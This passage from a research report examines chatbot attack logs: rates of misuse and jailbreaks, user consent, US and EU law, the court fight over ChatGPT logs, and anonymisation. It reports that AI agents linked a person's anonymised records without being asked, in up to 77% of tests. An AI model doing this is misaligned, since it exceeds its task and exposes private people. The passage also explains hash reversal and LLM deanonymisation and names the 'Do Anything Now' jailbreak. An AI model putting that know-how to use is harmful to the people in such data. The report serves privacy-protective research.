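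Measuring by revenue gives a very different result. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026) reports an estimate from the company's filing to go public that customers who had broken its rules accounted for 5 to 7% of revenue in the first nine months of 2026. This can't be read as 5 to 7% of messages or users, because large business customers account for a large part of such a figure, and it could include revenue from a great deal of legitimate work by a customer who broke the rules. Anthropic expects the share to shrink because it expanded enforcement in August and September, but warns that the estimate could change as it uncovers violations it had missed.

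Threat reports are even less suitable for estimating rates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and says they "aren't typical misuse". These cases show what capable attackers attempt, but a longer report the next year could reflect a larger investigation team as easily as more attacks.

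Business chatbots are largely missing from the providers' samples. The election analysis covers only Claude's consumer website, and Anthropic excluded its business customers from the pilot with outside researchers, as Tamkin and colleagues had from their study. These samples therefore can't be used to estimate how often shoppers try to override a shop's instructions to its chatbot.

CarbonBot, which sold carbon offsets, is closer to an ordinary business chatbot. But its rate of 6.7% comes from only 1,515 messages, none later than 2020, and people may treat a less capable chatbot worse than a modern one. The rate also covers only abuse. An operator today could see less abuse but many more attempts at prompt injection, especially if its chatbot can offer discounts or issue refunds.

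Most traffic to general-purpose chatbots is not hostile. Even on anonymous research sites, where users had no accounts to lose, classifiers flagged about 10% or less of user turns, and many of those were requests for erotica. The evidence doesn't support a single figure for commercial services. WildChat's 10.46% is probably too high an estimate of the share of toxic messages sent to a shop's chatbot, because few people go to a shop's website for erotica. Anthropic's 0.002% is certainly too low as a rate of all attacks, because it covers only breaches of election rules.

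An operator can get a better estimate from its own logs, even small ones. If the garden centre has 2,400 conversations in a year and careful reading finds no attacks, the true rate is probably below 3 ÷ 2,400, or one in 800. But one in 800 is still about 60 times Anthropic's election figure of one in 50,000, so finding no attacks in a year at one small shop can't show that attacks on business chatbots are that rare.

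## Deciding whether the logs may be studied: consent, ethical review and law

Every estimate in the previous section depended on reading what people had typed to a chatbot, or running software over it. Some of those people had clicked through a consent screen, some had accepted terms of use they may never have read, and others had only meant to send a friend a link to their chat. Before studying a log, researchers have to decide whether the users' agreement covers the study and, if it doesn't, whether anything else can justify it.

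### What users agreed to

Informed consent means that people know what will happen to their data, understand it, agree freely and can change their minds later. The main collections meet these conditions to very different degrees.

| Collection | Information given to users | How they agreed | How they could withdraw |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | Researchers may collect, use, publish and share the chats and connection details | Accepted a consent screen, then confirmed publication in a second window | No procedure in the paper |
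| LMSYS-Chat-1M | Terms of use that allow the release of conversations | Accepted the terms | No procedure in the paper |
| ToxicChat | A notice on the Vicuna demonstration that the service may redistribute dialogues under an open licence | Used the demonstration | No procedure in the paper |
| ShareLM | The plugin records chats for public release | Installed it and accepted its terms | Delete a chat within 24 hours, or ask for its removal later |
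| Shared links | The chatbot will put the conversation on a web page | Created the link | Delete the link, though copies may remain |

Among the large logs, *WildChat* comes closest to informed consent. Its first screen covered the collection of text and technical details, their use for research and product development, and storage for as long as necessary. The second covered only publishing and sharing, the most important point, so even users who skipped the first screen had to click past it. Zheng and colleagues obtained consent through the terms of use on the LMSYS site. People rarely read terms of use, so accepting them is weak evidence of knowing what they contain.

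Users who know that their chats will be published may not understand what that allows others to do. The Vicuna notice that Lin and colleagues quote names the CC-BY licence, which lets anyone copy and reuse the text, even commercially, if they credit the source. Many users wouldn't have known that from the name. WildChat's public version replaces each IP address with a scrambled code, but the same address always gets the same code, and the researchers acknowledge that others could use the codes and browser headers to link one user's conversations. A person who agreed to publish a chat about a medical problem may not have realised that strangers could connect it to their other chats.

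Users were free to leave all of these sites, though WildChat's free access to GPT-4 put some pressure to consent on people who couldn't afford a subscription. That pressure seems mild, since nobody needed GPT-4 for anything essential and OpenAI offered a weaker chatbot for free.

Withdrawal is the hardest condition to meet, because in practice users can fully withdraw only before their chats are published. ShareLM's users can pause recording, delete chats before the upload, and ask for published chats to be removed. But Don-Yehiya and colleagues warn them that someone has very likely downloaded an older copy by then. An open licence also allows people who already have a copy to keep using it.

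People who shared links to their conversations chose to make a page available, but they did not agree to take part in research, and some didn't realise how public the page was. *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (Tran, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports that in August 2025 researchers discovered Google was indexing ChatGPT conversations that users had inadvertently shared, some of which contained passport numbers and medical records. Someone who posted a link on a public forum is more likely to have wanted readers than someone whose link a researcher found in a web archive, so careful researchers would record where they found each link.

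### What the companies' policies allow

Most chatbot users have agreed only to a provider's privacy policy. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) analysed 28 policies and related documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as they stood in May 2025. They concluded that all six companies appear to train their models on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, they relied on a notice in the chatbot's interface because the company's written policies didn't address the question. Business customers' chats are typically excluded by default, while consumers have to find a way to opt out, if there is one.

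Providers vary widely in how long they keep chats. Anthropic keeps them for five years, or 30 days if the user has opted out of training. Google keeps them for 18 months by default, or three years if human reviewers have examined them. King and colleagues classify Amazon, Meta and OpenAI as keeping chats indefinitely, and found that all six companies they studied seem to keep at least some data indefinitely, mainly for safety investigations or quality checks. Chats that a provider has flagged as attacks may therefore be among those it keeps longest.

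Four of the six also appear to train on children's chats. Google trains on chats from users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in. Amazon, Meta and OpenAI accept users aged 13 and over and don't describe any different treatment for minors, so King and colleagues infer that these companies probably train on minors' chats by default. Microsoft excludes signed-in users under 18 from training. Anthropic doesn't accept anyone under 18 but didn't check ages when people opened accounts.

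The most important change after May 2025 was at Anthropic, which had trained only on the chats of users who opted in. In August 2025 it announced that it would use everyone's chats unless they opted out, and King and colleagues included this in their count. OpenAI says in *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025, last updated that October) that it permanently removes chats within 30 days of a user deleting them, unless it has a legal or security reason to keep them. Its indefinite retention therefore mainly concerns chats that users leave in their history. King and colleagues warn that such policies change often, so a study that relies on one should save a dated copy.

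These policies are a poor substitute for consent to research. Anthropic and OpenAI both reserve the right to use data for research after removing identifying details, but a user could easily miss this because the terms are scattered. King and colleagues had to read six OpenAI documents to piece together its practices. Leaving a default setting unchanged is also weak evidence of what a person wants.

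### Which uses people accept

When researchers can't ask the people in a log, they can still ask users in general what they would accept. Tran and colleagues did this using contextual integrity, the view that a flow of information respects privacy when it fits the norms of the setting where people gave it. On this view, a patient who tells a doctor about an illness hasn't made that information available to an employer. Five things define a flow: the kind of information, the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, and the conditions of transfer, such as consent or confidentiality.

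The researchers surveyed 300 adults in the United States who used ChatGPT at least monthly. Each read 30 short scenarios in which someone shared their ChatGPT conversations. Seven details varied at random: the recipient, its location, the purpose, which conversations it received, whether the user had been asked or informed, whether the chats were anonymised, and whether personal details had been removed. Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate each scenario was and how much it would concern them.

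The average rating for appropriateness was only 37.6. The researchers then estimated how much each detail mattered, starting from a scenario in which a US hospital received all of a user's conversations to improve people's experience of AI. The user had been asked for consent, and the chats were anonymised and stripped of personal details.

| Scenario | Appropriateness, or change from the starting scenario |
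|---|---|
| Starting scenario | 41.4 |
| User not informed of the collection | −4.2 |
| User informed but not asked | −0.4 (not significant) |
| Chats not anonymised | −1.4 |
| Personal details left in | −2.0 |
| Recipient is a university computer scientist | +1.0 (not significant) |
| Purpose is a public dataset for AI research | +0.1 (not significant) |
| Purpose is studying AI's risks to society | +0.4 (not significant) |

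Participants rated a university scientist about the same as an insurance company, and a public research dataset about the same as personalised advertising. Given the precision of the estimates, none of the three research-related changes in the table is likely to raise the average rating by more than about three or four points.

Consent and anonymisation made only a small difference. Removing all three safeguards would lower the rating from 41.4 to about 33.8. Even with all of them in place, a scenario resembling WildChat, in which a university scientist builds a public dataset, would be rated about 43, still below the midpoint of the scale. Researchers can't assume the public will approve of a log study just because it followed a good procedure.

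The survey has weaknesses that may have hidden stronger preferences. Half the participants finished the questionnaire in 17.5 minutes or less, and some may have skimmed scenarios that differed in only a few words. The scenarios in which the user was asked for consent didn't include the user's answer, so participants could have imagined that the user refused. This may explain why asking scored no better than informing. None of the scenarios involved studying attacks. People might be more willing to share chats to catch malware writers than to improve advertising, or they might worry more about being falsely accused.

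### Can public benefit replace consent?

Researchers who study shared links or a provider's traffic usually don't have each user's informed consent. The argument for studying the logs anyway combines four claims.

The research has to bring a benefit that the public couldn't get in another way. Logs can show how common attacks are, which contests and laboratory tests can't, but many log studies deliver much less. If researchers run a toxicity classifier over a million private chats and report the result as a count of jailbreaks, they have intruded on many people without measuring jailbreaks. The benefit has to come from the particular study, including its definitions and sample.

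Asking everyone for consent must also be impracticable. Researchers usually can't contact people who shared their chats through public links, and if they could, hostile users would probably refuse more often than others, which would bias the results. But WildChat's researchers did ask more than 200,000 visitors, and a provider could ask every user at the next login. Researchers can reasonably go ahead without consent if they can't reach people, but not because they expect them to refuse, since the purpose of consent is to let people refuse.

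Researchers who haven't asked users for consent will find it hard to establish that most would have agreed. *PrivacySim* (Flemings and Annavaram, 2026) tested how well nine language models could predict 1,000 real people's answers to questions about sharing data. The models received information about each person's experience with technology, attitudes to privacy and, in some cases, demographics. The best model was right 40.4% of the time, even with credit for near misses on the 100-point scale. People's stated attitudes were often not the best guide to their choices. A model's predictions can't replace asking the users in a log, and researchers' own guesses may be no better.

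Once researchers have removed names and restricted access, most conversations probably pose little risk to users, but a few users could still lose a job or a marriage. The people judging the risk are often the people who want the data, and independent review helps with this conflict of interest. Storing less data limits the damage if security fails. Tran and colleagues report that WotNot, a chatbot provider, exposed over 340,000 private chat logs through an unprotected cloud system in December 2024.

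Finally, the argument assumes that a large benefit and a small risk can morally justify using people's words without permission. Critics can object that researchers may wrong a person without harming them. Someone who secretly reads a diary wrongs its owner even if the owner never finds out. The best reply is that people already accept a similar exchange in medicine, where researchers study patients' records under strict rules and future patients benefit. But patients know that a hospital keeps records, while many chatbot users may think of their chats as more like private notes.

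The argument is strong enough to justify counting attacks in a log without individual consent, if an independent body has approved the study and the provider tells users about it and lets them opt out. It is a much weaker reason to publish the conversations, because researchers can count attacks without letting anyone else read the logs.

### Attackers, bystanders and children

A person who attacks a chatbot gives its operator a reason to investigate. The attacker loses some privacy from the operator, for the purpose of protecting the service, but keeps most of it from everyone else. Similarly, a shoplifter can't reasonably complain that a guard watched the security footage, but the shop has no right to post it online or give it to anyone who is curious.

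Researchers also have practical reasons to be cautious. They can't tell who is an attacker until they or their software have read the messages, and some of the people they flag will be innocent. Most of WildChat's leading jailbreaks were for erotica, and exposing someone's sexual fantasies would be far too harsh a punishment for tricking a chatbot into writing them. A person who asks for malware in one message may discuss depression in the next. Researchers should therefore give attackers' chats at least the same protection as other people's, and leave action against dangerous users to a separate procedure.

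Third parties have a stronger complaint than users because they took no part in the conversation. If a visitor asks the garden centre's chatbot to insult a colleague called Sam, the visitor may have accepted the site's terms, but Sam hasn't, and the visitor can't consent on Sam's behalf. Sam may also be easier to identify than the visitor, who never had to give a name. ShareLM's contact form lets people report other users' conversations that break its terms, but Sam would first have to know that the conversation exists. Researchers can protect people like Sam by removing their details before anyone labels the messages and by recording only that the target was a private person.

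Children are hard to protect because most logs don't contain ages. WildChat and the LMSYS site didn't require registration, so they had no account data showing which users were under 18. Guessing age from the text would mean examining everyone's chats more closely, and would often fail. A study can discard conversations in which users give an age under 18 or mention their year at school. This will miss many children, and could make the results less accurate if teenagers try jailbreaks more often than adults. A reasonable compromise is to keep these conversations in the totals, never quote them, and delete the text once the labelling is finished.

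### How US ethics boards treat existing logs

In the United States, the Common Rule (45 CFR part 46) governs research on people when a participating federal agency conducts or funds it. Many universities apply similar standards to their other research, but a company that studies its own users with its own money usually falls outside the rule.

A review board first has to decide whether a log study involves "human subjects". Under section 46.102(e) of the US Common Rule, it does if researchers interact with people to obtain information, or if they use private information from which they could readily identify someone. If researchers receive an existing log from which they can't readily identify anyone, the study generally isn't human-subjects research, and the rule doesn't require consent or review. This is hard to decide for chat logs, because a user may have mentioned an employer, a street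 or an illness that remains after the account names are removed.

Even research on identifiable information can be exempt from most of the requirements. Section 46.104(d)(4) covers secondary research, which uses information that people gave for some other purpose. The research is exempt if the information is publicly available, or if the researchers record it without identifiers and neither contact the people nor try to identify them. A conversation that can be found through a search engine because its user shared a link is publicly available in the ordinary sense, even if the user shared it by mistake, so the exemption can cover a study that many users would object to. It is less clear whether the WildChat and LMSYS conversations count as publicly available, because people must accept terms before downloading them.

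If no exemption fits, a board can still waive consent under section 46.116(f)(3). The study must involve no more than minimal risk, and the researchers must show that they couldn't practicably do it without the waiver or without identifiable information. The waiver must not harm users' rights or welfare, and the researchers should inform users afterwards where appropriate. These conditions resemble the argument from public benefit, but someone other than the researcher decides whether a study meets them.

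The rule's exemption for secondary research also covers children's information, although research that involves interacting with children normally needs a parent's permission. Under section 46.111(a)(2), a board weighing a study's risks should not consider the possible long-range effects of applying its findings. A board could therefore approve a collection of working jailbreaks because it posed little risk to the people who wrote them, without considering how later readers might use the jailbreaks.

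An ethics board at Don-Yehiya and colleagues' institution approved ShareLM, whereas the WildChat paper describes internal reviews by the legal team at the Allen Institute for AI, covering data protection law and ethical standards. Lawyers can judge whether a release is legal, but an ethics board must, under section 46.107, include at least one scientist, one non-scientist and one person from outside the institution, who may be more willing to question whether the study should go ahead.

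### What European data protection law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), or Regulation 2016/679, applies to data that relate to an identifiable person, whether or not the work is called research. Under Article 3, it can also cover organisations outside the EU that offer services, even free ones, to people there. WildChat's paper traces 3.58% of its users' IP addresses to Germany and 3.42% to France, so a US research group can't assume that the GDPR is irrelevant.

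The GDPR doesn't cover anonymous information (Recital 26). Replacing names with codes doesn't make a log anonymous if someone could reasonably use other information to identify the people in it. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), the EU's Court of Justice held that coded data may be personal data for an organisation that can identify the people but not for a recipient that can't. The provider and an outside researcher can therefore have different legal duties for the same log.

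Anyone who handles personal data needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6. The most plausible for a log study are the users' consent, the legitimate interests of the organisation doing the research, and, for a public university, a task in the public interest.

Article 4 of the GDPR requires consent to be a specific, informed and freely given choice. Under Article 7, a request for consent inside a longer document must be clearly distinguishable from the rest, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it. WildChat's separate window makes the request easier to distinguish than a term in LMSYS's conditions of use does, though neither paper describes an easy way to withdraw. This doesn't show that either collection was unlawful, since an organisation can rely on a legal basis other than consent.

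The GDPR relaxes several rules for research. Article 5 treats research as compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, and allows longer storage. Under Article 14, researchers who got the data from someone else don't have to inform each person if that would take disproportionate effort. Article 17 limits the right to have data erased if erasure would seriously damage the research. In return, Article 89 requires safeguards, such as using as little data as possible and working without identifiable data when the study allows it. Researchers still need a legal basis under Article 6.

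Attack logs are likely to contain special categories of data under Article 9 of the GDPR, including information about health, political opinions, religion, sex life and sexual orientation. Using such data is forbidden unless an exception applies in addition to the usual legal basis. One exception is explicit consent. Another is research under EU or national law with suitable safeguards, so the answer can differ between countries such as Ireland and Germany. A third covers data that people have "manifestly made public" themselves. A user who posts a chat about their own illness on a public forum may meet that test, but someone who meant to send a link to one friend probably doesn't. The exception can't cover another person's illness that the user disclosed.

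Some obscene messages are not sensitive data in this sense, because a person can ask for an erotic story without revealing anything about their own life. But a researcher would often have to read the story to tell whether it is sensitive, and a user who requests the same theme for months may reveal a lot about themselves.

Labelling people as attackers can also raise a problem under Article 10, which restricts the handling of data about criminal offences to official authorities or cases that the law specifically authorises. A list of named account holders who had tried to obtain malware might cause difficulty, but a label on an anonymous message is unlikely to. Article 8 requires a parent's authorisation when an online service relies on the consent of a child below an age that each country sets between 13 and 16. An anonymous service can't easily tell when it needs that authorisation.

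### The court fight over ChatGPT's logs

The largest known transfer of ChatGPT conversations to outsiders resulted from a lawsuit. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles to build their AI systems, and other news organisations have brought similar claims. The plaintiffs wanted the logs as evidence of how ChatGPT reproduces their work.

By late May 2025, a court order required OpenAI to preserve chats it would otherwise have deleted, including those users had chosen to delete. According to OpenAI, the order covered consumer accounts, small-team accounts and most API customers, but not the enterprise and education versions or customers whose contracts prevent OpenAI from storing their data. Law360 reports that District Judge Sidney Stein refused in June to lift the order despite OpenAI's privacy objections.

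OpenAI's duty to preserve new chats ended on September 26, 2025, under an agreement with the news organisations that the court approved in October. The company still had to keep the data it had already set aside. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that this data excluded chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK, and that OpenAI also had to keep preserving the output of certain accounts. OpenAI may therefore have kept a chat deleted in July 2025 for longer if the user was in Ohio than if the user was in Paris.

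The plaintiffs also wanted to see the conversations. According to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times' lawsuit*, they first demanded 1.4 billion. They later sought 20 million, which OpenAI had drawn at random from consumer chats between December 2022 and November 2024. In November 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered the company to hand these over, and in December she refused to reconsider.

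OpenAI argued that this would invade the privacy of people who had nothing to do with the case. In a statement quoted by Gizmodo, it said the plaintiffs conceded that more than 99.99% of the chats were irrelevant, which would leave fewer than 2,000 relevant ones. The Times replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would anonymise the chats and a court order would restrict their use. Wang agreed that these protections were adequate. Ryan Kriger, a lecturer at the University of Vermont, argued in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI's Privacy Bet in Copyright Suit Puts Chatbots on Alert* that a company that really cared about privacy wouldn't collect all this data.

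OpenAI had offered to search the sample and produce only the chats that involved the plaintiffs' work. ABA Journal's *ChatGPT creator must turn over 20M chat logs in copyright litigation* reports that Wang rejected the offer and that Stein upheld Wang's orders on appeal. Berg (2026), in *OpenAI Told To Produce 20M ChatGPT Logs In Copyright Case*, dates Stein's ruling to January 5, 2026. OpenAI says it has complied. OpenAI's proposed search would have had the same weakness as any search of a log, because the plaintiffs couldn't have seen what it missed.

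In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce 88 million more logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President's Diary in IP Suit* (2026). These logs date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop ChatGPT from repeating copyrighted books and articles. In July the news organisations asked the court to punish OpenAI. They accused it of deleting logs and of concealing for two years that it had tools to search them, according to Law360's *OpenAI Accused Of Hiding Evidence In NYT Copyright Fight*. *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included, against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026) reported on November 2 that the judge had not yet ruled on the main question, whether copyright law allows OpenAI to train on the articles without permission.

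The two sides also disagree about who misused ChatGPT. OpenAI says the Times hopes to find users who tried to get round its paywall, and accuses the Times of manipulating prompts to make ChatGPT repeat articles. If the newspaper's test prompts appear in a log, a researcher who can't identify the sender might count them as jailbreaks, although the Times wrote them to collect evidence for a lawsuit.

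The rulings don't give researchers any right to see the logs. The court weighed privacy against the needs of one lawsuit, and the recipients may use the chats only under its restrictions. But the case affects what researchers can honestly promise. OpenAI had told users that it would remove deleted chats within 30 days, with legal exceptions that few people would have expected to matter, and a court order overrode that practice for several months. A university that holds raw chats could receive a similar demand. In the United States, a certificate of confidentiality under section 301(d) of the Public Health Service Act can protect some identifiable research data from courts. Without one, the safest course is to delete the raw text on a schedule fixed before the study starts, since deleting it after a lawsuit begins could be an offence against the court.

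## Removing what identifies people

Under both US and European rules, researchers' duties depend heavily on whether anyone could work out who wrote the conversations. The teams that released the main collections first tried to remove personally identifiable information (PII), meaning details such as names, addresses or numbers that point to a particular person. Enough usually remains for others to tell which conversations came from the same user, and sometimes to name that user.

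WildChat's researchers used software to find personal details because a million conversations were too many to check by hand. They searched text in ten languages for names, numbers, addresses and links with Presidio, a free Microsoft tool, and spaCy, a language-processing program that recognises names. Software can recognise an email address by its pattern, but it has to guess from context whether "Rose" is a person or a flower. The researchers looked up the region of each IP address and then replaced the address with a code called a hash.

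For LMSYS-Chat-1M, Zheng and colleagues dropped conversations in which they found personally identifiable information (PII) and left the rest unedited. This protects the people in the dropped conversations completely, but any PII the search missed is still in the dataset. The researchers say they made their "best efforts" but don't explain how they searched or how many conversations they dropped.

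Lin and colleagues checked ToxicChat by hand, which is practical for about 10,000 messages. They replaced emails, phone numbers and addresses with generic placeholders, so the sentences still make sense. But they also sent users' text to two outside companies to use OpenAI's and Perspective's toxicity detectors. They considered this harmless, but a shop with customers' order details in its log would do better to run a detector on its own computers.

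### Reversing a hashed address

A hash function turns any input into a code of fixed length, and the same input always gives the same code. Nobody can calculate the input from the code, but hashing gives weak protection when there are few possible inputs, because an attacker can hash them all and see which one matches.

IPv4, the older and still common type of IP address, allows 2³² addresses, or about 4.3 billion. A computer that hashes a million addresses a second would try them all in about 72 minutes, and a good graphics card, which can hash a billion a second, would take less than five seconds. Someone who already knows an address needs to hash only that one, so an employer could hash its own office's address and look for staff conversations in the dataset.

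Researchers can prevent this by combining each address with a long random number, known as a secret key, before hashing it. An outsider who doesn't have the key can't test guesses. Publishing the key would defeat the purpose, and deleting it once the dataset is finished stops even the researchers from recovering the addresses. (The newer IPv6 format allows about 3.4 × 10³⁸ addresses, far too many to try, but without a key an attacker could still test an address they knew.)

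The WildChat paper doesn't mention a secret key when it describes the hashing, so readers can't tell from it how well the codes would resist such an attack. The problem doesn't arise with LMSYS-Chat-1M, whose public version has no user identifiers, or with ShareLM, whose identifiers are random and not derived from addresses.

To get a name from a recovered IP address, an attacker would still need the internet provider's records or another list that connects addresses to people, such as a file leaked from a forum.

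A secret key also doesn't prevent the linking through codes and browser headers that WildChat warns about, because every chat from one address still has the same code. If someone mentions their employer in one chat, their home town in another and an illness in a third, a reader of the logs can use the code to connect all three.

However, researchers need these links. Without them, nobody could have seen that Narotica's users kept coming back to the same jailbreak. One compromise is to change the key every month, so that the codes link chats only within that month. This would preserve much of the evidence about repeated attacks while making it harder to piece together a year of someone's chats. Monthly codes wouldn't support studies of how users change over longer periods, but researchers could do those under restricted access.

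### What the software missed in WildChat

Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues (2024), in *Trust No Bot*, examined what personally identifiable information (PII) was left in WildChat after the automatic removal. They sampled 5,000 English conversations, taking only one from each hashed address so that heavy users wouldn't dominate, and ran Microsoft Azure's PII detector on them. It found some kind of PII in over 70% of the conversations.

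That figure is much higher than the share of conversations that could identify someone. Most of the flags were for names of people and organisations, which can include fictional characters and well-known companies. The detector also made mistakes, such as labelling code as web links. Nor is the 70% Presidio's failure rate, because calculating that would require knowing how many details it had removed.

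Some of the rarer flags were more worrying. Email and street addresses were seldom flagged, but almost all of those flags were correct, and many of the addresses belonged to real people. The researchers discarded the passport category because it contained so many errors, but one of the flagged passport numbers was real. None of the strings flagged as international bank account numbers were account numbers, but most were access tokens for online services. A working token can be more dangerous than a name because a stranger might be able to use it to get into the service.

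The detector also found PII where researchers might not expect it, in 48% of translation requests and 16% of code-editing requests. People paste in whole letters and files, and a code file may begin with its author's name and email address.

Many revealing conversations contain nothing that a PII detector is designed to find. Mireshghallah and colleagues therefore had GPT-4 look for 11 kinds of sensitive topic:

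- academic and educational matters
- quoted computer code
- fandom
- hobbies and habits
- financial and corporate matters
- sex and erotica
- healthcare
- applications for jobs, visas and the like
- personal relationships
- emotions and mental health
- politics and religion

Almost 15% of the conversations mentioned a sensitive topic outside the usual PII categories. Hobbies and habits appeared in 8.7% of the sample, healthcare in 4.1%, and politics and religion in 0.7%. When the researchers checked 20 of GPT-4's positive labels for each topic, 87% were right on average. They didn't measure how many sensitive conversations GPT-4 had missed.

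Fiction is especially hard to anonymise. An erotic story may be full of names, ages and places, and neither software nor a human reader can easily tell whether a character is invented or is someone the user knows. Because so many jailbreaks seek erotica, this problem affects research on attacks more than most other research.

Even the chatbot's reply can identify the user. *Developing Story* (2024), a study of journalists' use of AI, searched two news agencies' websites for articles that closely resembled text the chatbot had written in WildChat. The matches confirmed that the agencies' journalists had made the requests. Removing every name from the log wouldn't have prevented this, because the users had published the chatbot's text themselves. Someone who used a jailbreak to get an erotic story and then posted it under a pen name could be found the same way.

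### The AOL search logs

The best-known failure to remove identifying details from logs came in August 2006, when the internet company AOL published about 20 million web searches for researchers to use. About 650,000 customers had made the searches over three months. AOL replaced each username with a single number, so all of a customer's searches could still be linked to one another.

Within days, reporters at The New York Times had identified one of the customers, a 62-year-old widow in Georgia. She had searched for landscapers in her town and for several people with her surname. She confirmed that the searches were hers, but said she had looked up some of the medical conditions for friends. A stranger with her search history could have identified her correctly and still been wrong about her health. Similarly, someone reading chatbot logs could correctly identify a user who had pasted in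 a friend's abusive message to ask what to do about it, but wrongly assume the user wrote the message.

AOL removed the file and apologised, its chief technology officer resigned, and two other employees lost their jobs. But people had already copied the data, and it still circulates. *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) used it to test whether a language model could identify people from their searches, as the reporters had. The researchers excluded histories in which people had searched for their own names or pasted in their résumés, then chose 40 that repeatedly mentioned the same places, jobs, institutions or unusual interests. A version of Google's Gemini that could search the web named ten people whose identities the researchers then confirmed from public evidence.

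The researchers picked histories that looked promising, so the result doesn't mean that a quarter of AOL's customers are identifiable. It does show that a dataset can become riskier after publication, as search tools improve and more information about people appears online, and the same may happen to chat logs that seem safe now.

### Identifying people with language models

Much of the recent evidence on re-identification comes from 1,250 interviews that Anthropic published in December 2025, after removing some identifying details. An AI tool had interviewed professionals, including scientists, about their use of AI. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used widely available models with web search to link some of the scientists' interviews to their published research. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, repeated the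 attempt with a different method. They also tested that method on users of Hacker News, a technology forum, after removing direct identifiers from summaries of their posts.

*AgentDoxx* (Wen and Li, 2026) tests how well Presidio protects against such attacks. Wen and Li generated artificial interviews from public facts about real people, so they knew the right answers, and masked the names with Presidio. The table compares these tests with those of Ko and colleagues, who also tested masked ChatGPT conversations.

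| Study | Material | Cases tried | Matched correctly | How the researchers checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li | Scientists' interviews | 24 | 6 | Published research |
| Lermen and colleagues | Scientists' interviews | 33 | 9 | Their own judgement |
| Lermen and colleagues | Hacker News profiles | 338 | 226 | Known identities |
| Ko and colleagues | AOL search histories | 40 | 10 | Public evidence |
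| Ko and colleagues | Masked ChatGPT conversations | 30 | 1 person | Known group of users |
| Wen and Li | Artificial interviews masked with Presidio | 143 | 122 by at least one model | Known identities |

The highest rates come from people who were unusually easy to find. The Hacker News users had linked to their own LinkedIn pages, and the people behind the artificial interviews had introduced themselves publicly on Reddit. Wen and Li also chose the 143 interviews from those that at least one model had identified before masking. Their search of all 1,250 real interviews produced only 43 matches (3.4%), and they couldn't be certain these were correct.

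Still, their test shows why removing names achieves so little. Presidio changed 0.42% of the characters, and the models' average success rate fell only from 75.1% to 62.0%. The remaining clues were in ordinary phrases about a job, a project and the years someone spent on it. "I ran the rose garden at a palace before I came to this shop" contains no name, but it could describe only a few people. When Wen and Li replaced true details with plausible false ones, the success rate dropped to 34.2%, but this put false information into the data.

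The ChatGPT test used the data most similar to a chatbot log. Ko and colleagues started with 1,916 conversations from their own group, which had at most 12 possible users. They selected 30 that touched on private matters, masked names, email addresses and file paths, and gave them all to the model together. The model correctly identified one member of the group by combining clues about affiliation, research topic, location and dated events. One case isn't enough to estimate how often this would happen, but the method suggests that the risk is greatest for people with many linked conversations and much smaller for someone who asked a single question.

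The attack is also cheap enough for a curious person to try on hundreds of profiles. Lermen and colleagues spent between $1 and $4 on each. Their system named the wrong person in 25 of the Hacker News cases, about one in ten of the names it gave. If the text came from an attack log, a mistake like that could lead someone to publicly accuse an innocent person of trying to obtain malware.

Researchers could also identify people by accident. In another experiment, Ko and colleagues gave AI agents an ordinary business question and two small tables, one of them anonymised, with one person appearing in both. Without being asked, Claude 4.5 linked that person's two records in 77% of these tests and GPT-5 did so in 13%. Telling the agents to protect privacy cut the rates to 7% and zero. A team that uses an agent to analyse logs should give it a similar instruction and keep it away from customer records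 and the web unless the study needs them.

No method removes every identifying detail, so some publishers also control who gets the data. Lin and colleagues planned a request form for ToxicChat. *sharetrawl*'s maintainers, who distribute a collection of publicly shared chats, approve each user, who must agree not to identify anyone, not to redistribute the data, and to delete conversations on request. These promises discourage honest researchers from being careless, but they are hard to enforce against someone who has already made a copy. Publishing summaries and keeping the text private is safer.

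### What removal does to the evidence of attacks

Removing names can also remove the evidence that an attack had a victim. For example, if a visitor asks a garden centre's chatbot to insult Sam and the software deletes the name, an annotator can't tell who the insult was aimed at. A placeholder such as "[person]" shows that the message named somebody, but not whether Sam is a colleague, a politician or a character in a film, which researchers studying harassment need to know.

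To preserve what kind of target was attacked, a program on a secure computer could label the target "private person", "public figure" or "fictional character" before masking the name. One authorised reader could check the uncertain cases, and everyone else would see only the label and the masked text. Using the same placeholder for the same person throughout a conversation would let researchers tell whether a user attacked one colleague ten times or ten colleagues once each.

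Masking can also hide whether an attack succeeded. Mireshghallah and colleagues found many jailbreak attempts that sought people's phone numbers or home addresses. If the published reply contains only "[phone number]", outsiders can't tell whether the chatbot revealed a real number or made one up. The team that holds the original text would have to check whether the number was real before masking it, and release the result as a label.

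Dropping whole conversations to remove PII, as Zheng and colleagues did, can change the share of attacks in a log. Suppose a log has 10,000 conversations, of which 100 are attacks, and a search finds PII in 10% of the ordinary conversations and 40% of the attacks. Dropping these would leave 60 attacks among 8,970 conversations, lowering the share from 1% to 0.67%. The share could also rise, because copied jailbreaks may contain less PII than the letters people paste in for translation. A team that drops conversations can avoid misleading readers by counting the attacks first and publishing the number of conversations it removed from each category.

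Copied jailbreaks are usually the least identifying part of an attack log. Hundreds of addresses sent "Do Anything Now" to WildChat, so finding it in a chat gives almost no help in identifying the user. Details the user adds, such as a colleague's name or a private fantasy, are far more revealing. For many questions about technique, researchers can keep only the shared wording and the number of users who sent it.

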